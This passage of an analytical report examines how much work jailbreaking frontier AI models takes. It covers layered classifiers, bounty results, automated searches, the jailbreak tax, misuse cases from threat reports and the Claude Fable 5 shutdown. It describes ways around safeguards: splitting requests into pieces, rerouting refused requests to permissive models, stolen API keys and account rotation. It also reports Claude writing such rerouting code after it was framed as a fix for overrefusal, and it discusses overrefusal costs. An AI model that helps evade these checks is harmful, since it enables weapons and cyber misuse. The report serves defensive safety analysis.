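The same test can't show whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have improved recently, because it found nothing in Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 or in the models that followed them. Over a longer period, Timm and colleagues say that these companies' safeguards have become much more robust, based on tests by FAR.AI and others. They attribute this to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic began to deploy in May 2025 and OpenAI in July. This explanation fits Davies's view that investment has mattered more than the models' intelligence.

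Protection may also have spread beyond biology. The model that Davies described in December 2025 took only 10 minutes to jailbreak for requests outside biology, but the institute's experts later needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks. Davies did not say which other requests he meant, and the two figures may come from different companies' models, so the comparison is weak evidence at best. If the institute's experts could still jailbreak GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, there is no sign yet that jailbreaks for cyberattacks take longer than they did with GPT-5.5.

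The evidence therefore supports the claim that attackers' costs have risen a great deal at the companies that have invested in safeguards, for the requests those companies chose to guard against. It is strongest for biological weapons, where the institute's measurements in hours and FAR.AI's tests both show an increase. There is no comparable evidence of a rise across the industry, and an attacker free to choose a model could still have found a universal jailbreak for about $58 in July 2026.

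A rise in cost on one test could also disappear as attackers improve. If a new program took 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that took an expert seven hours to find in 2025, the model would have become easier to jailbreak without changing. Testers would notice only if they attacked the old model again with the new tools. FAR.AI plans to add new models to its leaderboard and to revise its attacks from time to time. Unless it also reruns the revised attacks on older models, readers won't be able to tell from its figures for different years whether the safeguards or the attacks have improved.

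## Whether layers of defense multiply the attacker's work

FAR.AI's researchers said layered safeguards made Anthropic's and OpenAI's models much harder to jailbreak. But layers multiply an attacker's work only if they fail on different attacks. Anthropic's tests suggest that a few well-chosen layers add a lot of protection, but a 2026 study of seven safeguards found that most added almost none.

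### What each layer does

Suppose the publisher of detective novels protects its chat model with safety training, an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier checks each question before the model answers and blocks it if it looks like an attempt to find out who the culprit is. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut the answer off before the culprit's name appears.

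Account checks limit who can use the model, for example by requiring proof of identity, so a user who loses an account can't quickly replace it. Monitoring examines conversations afterwards, when there is time for a slower search. If it finds a jailbreak, the developer can ban the user and patch the safeguards.

Unlike classifiers, bans and account checks limit how often someone can try. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and each failure has a 2 percent chance of getting the attacker banned. The attacker will succeed with about one account in three before it is banned, and so will need about three accounts on average. Getting three accounts is easy if they are free, but much harder if each one requires a different person's passport.

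### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose two classifiers each miss 10 percent of attacks. If their failures are independent, the second misses 10 percent of what gets past the first, so together they miss 1 percent. An attacker who needed 10 attempts on average against one classifier would need 100 against both.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for the share of attacks that both layers miss:

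p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the failures. If ρ is 0, the failures are independent and only the first term remains. If ρ is 0.5, the two classifiers together miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent of attacks. The attacker then needs about 18 attempts, less than twice the 10 needed against one classifier. If ρ is 1, both classifiers miss the same 10 percent of attacks, so the second adds no protection.

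A layer can also be useless when the correlation is well below 1. If one classifier misses 10 percent of attacks and the other misses 1 percent, ρ can't exceed about 0.30, because the attacks that both miss can't outnumber those that the better one misses. At that maximum, the weaker classifier catches none of the attacks that get past the better one.

The formula describes a fixed collection of attacks, but an adaptive attacker looks for attacks that get past both layers. The miss rates therefore rise as the attacker learns, so a developer has to let people attack the complete system.

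### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers add an input classifier and an output classifier to a model that already has safety training. They are named after a "constitution", a list of allowed and blocked content written in ordinary language. For example, Anthropic allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

To train the classifiers, Anthropic gives the constitution to a model that has not learned to refuse, and has it write many harmful and harmless requests and answers. Software then translates and rewords these examples and puts some into the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognize the same content in many forms. Anthropic adds a separate pool of harmless text to reduce false alarms. Without the harmless categories in the constitution, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks at the same rate of false alarms.

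After every token, the output classifier estimates from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful, and gives a new score. The system stops the answer once the score passes a threshold. In about 1 percent of cases in a test on about 10,000 automated attacks, the classifier stopped the answer only after it had become harmful.

Anthropic then invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a prototype for money, and 183 of them took an active part over two months. Anthropic estimated that they spent 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval of about 3,200 to 7,400, so the usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" is near the low end. It offered each participant up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about CBRN weapons, and paid out $95,000 in total, mostly for partial successes.

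An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as answers from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. The best participant succeeded on six across all of their reports.

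One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak. The cause was a bug in the surrounding software, which kept sending text to the user for up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the attack. A miss rate measured on the classifier alone would not have included this failure of the layer.

To see what each layer contributed, the researchers ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts against the model with different safeguards switched on.

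| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training prevented only about one success in eight, probably because participants had changed many questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. The input classifier then stopped six-sevenths of the remaining attacks, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of what was left. Together the classifiers raised the average number of attempts per success 28-fold. This is good evidence that the output classifier was worth having. To know whether the two classifiers failed independently, we would also need the output classifier's miss rate when it works alone.

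Anthropic argued that the protection multiplies again when a project has many steps. In its simplified calculation, someone with an unprotected model has a 95 percent chance of completing each step. The prototype reduces this to 77 percent on average, because the person sometimes gets only part of the necessary detail. Over 50 steps, the chance of completing them all falls from about 8 percent (0.95⁵⁰) to about two in a million (0.77⁵⁰). But this result also depends on the steps being independent and on nobody getting a second try. Anthropic acknowledged that a real person could often recover from a mistake by asking another question.

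The prototype also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude's website. Anthropic trained an improved version to block only information about chemical weapons, and this version cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

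In the public challenge of February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a system of this kind. Four people got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

The challenge tested safety training and classifiers without the later layers. In normal operation, Anthropic could investigate users who kept setting off the classifiers and retrain the classifiers on what it found. Participants also had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The result shows that a system can stop more than 95 percent of a fixed set of attacks and still fail within a week against people who adapt. Because the conditions favored the attackers, it doesn't show how long the full set of layers would have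 lasted.

### The 2026 successor

Anthropic's researchers kept attacking the first design and found that dividing the work between two classifiers was a weakness. One classifier saw only the prompt and the other saw only the answer, but some exchanges are recognizably harmful only when both are read together. However, attacks that got past the classifiers could also make the model perform worse. When Anthropic applied two such attacks to a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74 percent to 49 percent under one and 32 percent under the other. A layer can therefore make the model less useful to an attacker even when it fails to stop the attack, although the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could look for methods that reduce performance less.

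The researchers replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities (attacks that worked on more than five of eight test questions) in 695,000 attempts against the pair, and 2 in 226,000 attempts against the single classifier. The rate fell by about half even with fewer layers. But with so few vulnerabilities, two equally robust systems would produce a result this favorable to the single classifier about one time in four, even if every attempt were independent.

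The single classifier took 50 percent more compute to run than the pair, so the researchers looked for a way to screen most of the traffic with less compute. They first put a small classifier in front of a larger one, and then replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the model's internal state as the model writes. The model has to compute that state anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. If the score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to the larger classifier and bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

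| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to break the final system, with rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. One vulnerability is too little evidence to prove that the system is more robust than the first design, but it clearly uses less computing. However, researchers have defeated layered systems, and outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence.

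Anthropic's headline 40-fold cut in computation is relative to the single classifier, which used the most computation of the four systems. Relative to the first design, the cut is about 29-fold. Anthropic also compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent, measured over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the 0.38 percent in its 2025 paper. But its newer copy of the first design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent, so most of that improvement didn't come from the new arrangement of layers.

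The new arrangement also loses a usual benefit of layers, that the second can catch what the first misses. The larger classifier checks only the roughly 5.5 percent of exchanges that the probe sends to it, so an attacker who completely evades the probe evades the whole system. Anthropic limits this risk by having the probe refer far more exchanges than the system finally blocks.

The probe is valuable partly because it makes different mistakes from the classifiers. The researchers compared scores on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people who had tried to jailbreak Anthropic's models. The probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, although all of them had learned from similar examples. Combining the probe with a classifier took much less computation than combining two classifiers and stopped more attacks,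 as the formula predicts when ρ is lower. But the comparison used old attacks, and someone who attacks the probe and classifier at once might find prompts that fool both.

### Seven safeguards, one of which did most of the work

In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether safeguards from the research literature fail on different attacks. They applied seven to Vicuna 7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, and attacked each with a program that adapted to it. The program tried to get help with 100 harmful requests, and the researchers repeated the experiment three times. They then used a second program that made about a thirtieth as many attempts per request. They also measured how many of 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones were refused with each safeguard in place.

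| Safeguard | Success of first attack | Success of second attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Probe of an early part of the model | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Check for unusual characters or words | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Probe of a middle part of the model | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
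| Vote among answers to altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Against the first attack, five of the seven safeguards made no measurable difference and a sixth helped a little. The seventh, a guard model, cut the attack's success rate from 74 to 3 percent. It is a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters that reads both prompts and answers. With all seven safeguards the rate was 2.3 percent, but the experiment was too small to distinguish this from the result with the guard model alone. A developer using all seven could truthfully advertise seven layers of defense, but the guard model alone would give it almost the same protection against this attack.

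Multiplying the attack's success rates against the six weaker safeguards greatly underestimates how often it beats them together. The product is about 14 percent, but when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked all six at once, the rate was 57 percent. Multiplying goes wrong because each rate already includes the model's own refusals, which the calculation then counts six times, and because a request that easily gets past one safeguard usually gets past the others easily too. A more careful prediction, which counted only the requests where the attack had beaten all six separately, was 47 percent, still too low. The best of the six allowed 65 percent on its own, so adding the other five improved the defense modestly.

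The study can't show that any two of the safeguards have a weakness in common. For pairs of the six weaker ones, the correlation between the requests on which they failed ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, but two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and this accounted for about 71 percent of the correlation between safeguards.

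We also can't put these correlations into the formula, because it applies to two layers that face the same prompt, and the program wrote a different prompt for each safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed separately tested the safeguards on the same 800 attack prompts. Four of the seven let nearly every prompt through and returned the model's answer unchanged, so their failures were almost perfectly correlated.

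The guard model, the one layer that had seemed worth keeping, barely helped against the second attack, which succeeded on 22 percent of requests with no safeguard and 19 percent with the guard model. The instruction that encourages refusal, which had been useless against the first attack, reduced the second attack's success rate to 7 percent. This is the best reason in the study for having several layers, because a developer doesn't know which attack will come next and different layers may stop different attackers. But an attacker who can choose between attacks will use whichever works best against the whole system.

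The study's figures may not apply to the largest commercial models. Both models it tested are small and date from 2023, and the researchers set four of the safeguards to block only about 1 percent of ordinary instructions. Its attacks also used one prompt at a time. On the second model, Llama 2 7B, none of 300 attempts got past all seven layers, but the combined system also refused every harmless request in the test.

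Anthropic's experience supports the broader lesson that the number and names of a developer's layers are a poor guide to how much work an attacker faces. The probe of Vicuna's middle layers blocked 89 percent of plainly worded harmful requests but none of the prompts from the first attack, while Anthropic's probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier on recorded jailbreaks. Both would appear as "a probe" in a list of safeguards. We need to know what each layer stops that the others miss, and how the whole system performs against people trying to get past all of its layers.

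### What harmless users pay

A second layer is useful against attackers when it fails on different attacks from the first, but it may then also refuse different harmless requests. Suppose two classifiers each block 1 percent of harmless requests. Together they block 1 percent if they block the same requests, but almost 2 percent if their mistakes are independent.

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the system refused 26 percent of the harmless requests with the guard model alone and 83 percent with all seven safeguards. The additional refusals included 23 requests that no safeguard had refused on its own, because some safeguards change how the model responds, which affects the layers after them. The six extra layers more than tripled the refusals without a measurable gain against the first attack. Most people ask fewer questions that resemble dangerous ones than this test included, so they would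 see fewer refusals.

Anthropic's successor system avoids many of these false refusals because a false alarm from the probe triggers a second check instead of a refusal. The system sends about 1 exchange in 20 to the larger classifier but refuses only 1 in 2,000. Nearly all of those refusals probably still affect harmless users. If one exchange in a million were truly dangerous, the system would refuse about 500 exchanges per million, and at least 499 of them would be harmless.

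Chemists may also meet far more refusals than the 0.05 percent average over all traffic suggests. The 2025 classifiers for chemical weapons blocked 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in one general test of knowledge, but 26 percent of those in a much harder test written by specialists. Anthropic found that they blocked 3.4 percent of requests in real conversations about chemistry, on top of the 3.6 percent that the model itself refused. The 2026 paper gives no comparable figure for the final system, but it reports that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

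Developers can also accept more false alarms. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, whose filters at first reacted to the question "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

For CBRN weapons, the trade-off looks good. Testers needed 30 hours to find the one serious weakness in the 2026 system, and most users will rarely notice its classifiers. The trade-off could be much worse for cyberattacks, because programmers who defend software ask many of the same questions as attackers.

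Computing cost is now a weak reason to leave classifiers out. If the first design still added 23.7 percent to the cost of running a model, its successor would add less than 1 percent. Developers could use some of the saving to run larger classifiers and reduce refusals, since Anthropic found in 2025 that larger ones generally blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions while catching the same share of attacks.

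## Whether the added cost lasts, and whom it stops

Anthropic's testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking its 2026 classifiers and found one serious weakness, but anyone they told about it could have used it without repeating that work. The work of finding a jailbreak deters attackers only if each of them has to do it. An attacker can avoid it by copying someone else's technique, automating the search, switching to a model with weaker safeguards, or downloading an open-weight model.

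### Sharing, patches and bans

FAR.AI's search, which cost an estimated $14,200, found no universal jailbreak for the two best-protected models. If someone else spent that much and found one, 100 users could split the cost at $142 each, or the finder could post the technique online for everyone else to use free.

Some people already sell access to jailbroken models, so their customers don't need to know how to jailbreak one. Google reported in February 2026 that an underground service called Xanthorox was advertised as an independent model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones.

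The $142 figure assumes that the technique works for as long as the users need it. If the developer blocks it first, someone has to search again. The cost for each user is then roughly:

cost per user = (C × D) / (T × N)

C is the cost of one search, D is the number of days the users need help, T is the number of days a technique works before the developer blocks it, and N is the number of users who share the cost. The formula applies when D is at least T.

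A technique that nobody blocks costs each of the 100 users $142 for a 60-day project. Anthropic said in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. If it blocks each technique after ten days, the users need six searches and pay $852 each. If it blocks each one after a day, they need 60 searches and pay ten times as much, $8,520 each.

However, T starts when attackers begin to use the technique, which may be long before the developer learns of it. If a developer takes 29 days to notice a jailbreak and one day to fix it, the technique lasts 30 days, and halving the repair time would shorten that by only 12 hours. Rich Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. A better way to report jailbreaks might raise attackers' costs more than faster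 repairs would.

Sharing a technique also makes the developer more likely to discover it, because 100 people are using it instead of one. If sharing cut the technique's life from 60 days to about 14 hours, each of the 100 users would pay as much per day of use as someone who kept it secret. A group with a serious project therefore has a reason to pay the full cost itself and keep the technique secret. Casual users are more likely to rely on techniques that circulate widely and soon stop working.

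The formula also assumes that every search takes the same effort. A patch that blocks only one version of a technique may leave a close variant that is easy to find, while a patch that fixes the underlying weakness should make the next search harder.

Users can't share the cost of bans in the same way. Suppose each user loses an account every five days and pays $50 for a new one. Each user would then spend $600 over 60 days, more than four times the $142 for the jailbreak itself.

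Many attackers have found cheap ways to replace accounts. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), some use automated sign-ups, free trials and a rotating supply of accounts to access models anonymously. Others steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a politically motivated hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The key's owner gets the bill, and the attack looks like the owner's activity. Banning such an account may hurt the victim more than the attacker, who can switch to another stolen key.

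### Automated searches

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had fully automated the development of universal jailbreaks. It also reported what it believed was the first automated success against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which were among the strongest safeguards in use.

Automation can lower the cost per user because a program can repeat a search without another week of an expert's time. Suppose it reduces the cost of a search from $14,200 to $1,000. Even if the developer blocks every technique after one day, the 100 users with a 60-day project would each pay $600 instead of $8,520. The developer would have to block techniques about 14 times as fast to restore the old price.

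An attacker must first build or obtain such a program, and AISI has experts whom few criminals could hire. Developers can use automation too, as OpenAI did when it trained a model to attack its own browser agent. AISI worked with companies on their defenses after finding jailbreaks in their models. If a developer runs the same search first, it can fix what it finds before anyone exploits it. But the hours that human testers spent on a system before such programs existed are no longer a good guide to how long it would withstand attack.

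### Moving to another model

A refusal does little to stop an attacker if another model will answer, and a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost only about $58. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, defenders hope the attacker gives up or attracts attention before reaching a model that will answer.

In an example from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, one of the company's classifiers blocked a request in May for help with a grant application. The proposed research would change how well the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer its models. The platform's developer had built a system that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

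Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. The developer then extended the rerouting to all biology requests and added a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer presented it as a way to deal with overrefusal. The classifier worked as Anthropic designed it, but its main effect was that another company's model answered the requests, and the chikungunya research continued.

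Such switching seems to be common among the groups that developers catch. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company was increasingly finding attackers who appeared to use several AI models. The company's 2026 report of the same title describes the same practice and adds that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation.

An attacker who switches to a less capable model may still get less help. Also in May 2026, Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models block this subject, so all the exchanges were with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, among the weakest models Anthropic offered. Anthropic estimated that the researcher got mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less uplift than a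 stronger model would have given. This is the best real example of safeguards reducing uplift without stopping the user, although the estimate is Anthropic's own.

### Open-weight models

With an open-weight model, the attacker has no account to lose and the developer can't patch the downloaded copy, so T in the formula can be as long as the attacker likes. Most of the remaining cost is in running the model.

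FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reports that an older, publicly known jailbreak worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. People with little skill can reuse the same text for many requests.

An open-weight model is a good substitute only if it can do what the attacker needs. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. For cyberattacks, the gap is narrower. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro and another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

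Removing dangerous material from the training data is one of the few safeguards that might still work after someone downloads the model. AISI reported in October 2026 that this worked well for open-weight protein models and left their other abilities largely intact. But the protection did not necessarily last if someone trained the model further. Having to retrain a model would still be a real obstacle for someone who lacks the data or the skill, though less so for a laboratory.

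### Whether jailbroken models give worse answers

A jailbreak could also lower the quality of the answers an attacker gets. This would be a useful safeguard, because it would affect even someone who copied the technique for free.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named the loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. It is hard to check whether instructions for a bomb are correct, so they made models refuse questions on harmless subjects with known answers, such as mathematics. They then tried eight jailbreaks on these models and measured accuracy on five benchmarks. All eight got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92 percent, which would leave an attacker with answers that were nearly always wrong.

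In May 2026, four Anthropic researchers reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that the tax had become much smaller. They tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked real products, on five Claude models ranging from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They measured dangerous abilities indirectly, using five benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might.

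They measured how much of its normal accuracy a model lost when jailbroken. A model that scores 80 percent normally and 60 percent when jailbroken has lost 25 percent. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 percent on average, while Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to the maximum, lost 7.7 percent. At that setting, Opus 4.6 with a jailbreak scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 without one on every benchmark. An attacker who can jailbreak the best model may therefore get more from it than from a weaker model that needs no jailbreak.

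Individual jailbreaks also differ widely from the average. The strongest one in the study, an automated attack, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2 percent. It got past Anthropic's latest classifier 92 to 100 percent of the time on 25 harmful biology questions put to the three protected models. Some other jailbreaks also got past the classifier fairly often, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. When Zhu and colleagues compared versions of the automated attack, they found no sign that those best at evading the classifier did more damage to the answers. A developer therefore can't assume that stronger classifiers will force attackers to accept worse answers.

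The tax remains on some tasks. Across all the models, the performance loss was 21.8 percent on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12 percent on the one that required the least. In a preliminary test in which the model had to carry out a task instead of answering questions, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40 percent.

Even a small loss of accuracy can matter in a long project, as in Anthropic's calculation for its first classifiers. A model that gets each of ten independent steps right 90 percent of the time, with no retries, completes all ten 35 percent of the time. A 7.7 percent reduction in its accuracy at each step lowers this to 16 percent, and a 33.1 percent reduction lowers it to 0.6 percent.

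The study covers one company's models and uses multiple-choice questions, which are easier than guiding someone through an experiment. But AISI's universal jailbreaks also reduced models' accuracy only slightly. Anthropic's researchers had no obvious reason to make their employer's safeguards look weaker, and they advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe. That advice seems right for the most capable models, especially where an attacker mainly needs facts.

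### Who is stopped

Developers' threat reports are the main public evidence about real attackers, but we can't use them to estimate what share of attackers the safeguards stop. The companies choose which cases to include, and they can't report misuse that went undetected. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as notable rather than typical. Many users in these reports got help without needing a jailbreak, so the cases are better evidence about safeguards as a whole than about the cost of jailbreaking.

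Curious people are probably the easiest to stop, because they have little reason to spend hours on a jailbreak or risk an account they use for other things. But there appear to be no public figures for how many try a few wordings and give up, or how many succeed with a technique they found online, so the claim that safeguards stop most of them rests on testers' results and common sense.

Anthropic designed its safeguards against biological weapons mainly to stop novices who want to cause serious harm. Novices also have the most to gain from a model. In one study, the UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those who used only the internet. Novices would probably take far longer than the institute's experts to jailbreak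 a well-protected model. Safeguards can therefore deny them valuable help, provided that no working jailbreak is circulating and no comparable model is easier to use.

No developer appears to have published a case in which safeguards demonstrably stopped a novice from making a biological weapon. All five biological cases in Anthropic's report involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It says it knows of no company that had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. The lack of published cases involving novices could mean that safeguards deter them, that few try, or that companies don't detect or disclose the attempts.

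The evidence that people get past safeguards is much better in cybersecurity. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that technical skill no longer separated low-risk attackers from high-risk ones. The hacker who used stolen keys took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Anthropic thinks an operation like this would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

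Refusals can fail to prevent malware development even when the model recognizes a malicious request. OpenAI described a Russian-speaking user who asked ChatGPT directly for malicious software and was refused. He then asked for separate pieces of code, which OpenAI thinks he probably assembled himself. The refusals made him do more of the work, so they would have been a greater obstacle to someone who didn't know how the pieces fit together.

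Funded criminals can afford the costs that testers have measured. One group in Anthropic's report demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from a single victim. Even at the lower figure, $14,200 is less than 1 percent of the possible return. Access controls did keep this group from reaching one target, a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, partly to reach that model, and tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed.

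Anthropic also found affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, using Claude in their attacks. They used one stolen key for about three weeks. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to them, but by then they had taken more than a terabyte of data from one company. Similarly, in an earlier case, Anthropic banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation, then built a classifier to find others like it (Anthropic, 2025). Bans and classifiers that follow an attack can protect later victims but come too late for the first ones.

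States have the money and staff to outlast most safeguards. Anthropic disrupted a Russian espionage operation that had targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group had used Claude to build tools, organize stolen data and attack computers directly. In another case, a researcher with apparent links to China's military designed software to help disable air defenses, and its default scenario used targets in Taiwan. He used Claude alongside a model he ran on an internal network, where no outside company could monitor or ban him.

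Some requests from states do fail. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The refusal alone does not show that the campaign stopped.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable and most heavily protected models. The only case in its report that involved either was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is encouraging, but Fable was available for only part of the period the report covers, and attackers may have preferred models with weaker safeguards. Attackers who got past both the safeguards and the monitoring wouldn't appear in the report.

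### What a delay is worth

Supporters of the new goal can accept most of this and still argue that a delay is valuable. The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning that AI has a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it cheaply. During that time, developers can patch safeguards, companies can repair software and governments can prepare. Safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can lengthen the buffer, though they can't make it permanent.

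Open-weight models limit how long a closed model's safeguards can delay attackers. If an open-weight model matches a closed one after five months, the closed model's safeguards delay attackers by at most about five months, even if they hold for ten years. The value of stronger safeguards therefore depends partly on the gap between open and closed models, and AISI found that this gap had shrunk in cybersecurity.

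A few months can be enough to fix software. Google believes that criminals used an AI model to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw in a widely used administration tool and planned to use it against many targets. Google found the flaw and worked with the tool's maker, which may have prevented the attack. The safeguards on whatever model the criminals used had not stopped them, but there was still time for a defense outside the model to work.

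AI can also shorten the delay that such defenses cause. The Russian group in Anthropic's report set up AI agents to check whether security products detected its malicious software and, if so, to rebuild the software until it went undetected. Recognizing an attacker's tools used to give defenders time, because the attacker had to make new ones by hand. If agents can make new ones in hours, recognizing the last attack will no longer help for long, and defenders will need to find and repair the underlying flaws during the buffer.

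Five months would achieve much less against a new disease. Institutions could restrict access to dangerous materials or watch more closely for outbreaks, but they couldn't count on developing and distributing a new treatment in that time. Chikungunya, the virus in Anthropic's first biological case, still has no licensed treatment. A delay is therefore most useful against biological weapons if it lasts for years, which would only happen if open-weight models still couldn't give the same help.

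## Claude Fable 5 and the demand for safeguards that cannot be bypassed

In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's two most capable models after Amazon reported a single jailbreak. In an essay responding to the dispute, Goertzel understood the government to be demanding a model that nobody could jailbreak. No major developer seems to have promised that. Anthropic defended itself using the newer standard, under which a narrow jailbreak is expected and does not mean the safeguards have failed. The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days, and Anthropic and other companies began writing a scale for grading jailbreaks.

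### From release to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected.

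On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that it had jailbroken the new model. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House himself.

Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and cited a national security threat without giving details.

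The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic would need a license to supply either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the order as the first known US use of export controls of its kind.

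### What the government wanted

Officials and people close to them gave several reasons for the order, and each implies a different standard for safeguards. The literal standard is a model that nobody can jailbreak, so a model fails if a single prompt succeeds. But an official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This is an argument for delay, much like the UK AI Security Institute's argument for an adaptation buffer, and it doesn't require perfect safeguards.

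Another source, who was familiar with the government's thinking, told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and had dismissed the jailbreak as isolated. The source said the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. If that is true, the government would have accepted a quick repair, which is close to what Anthropic had promised in its policy since 2023. Officials may have wanted different things, so there may have been no single demand.

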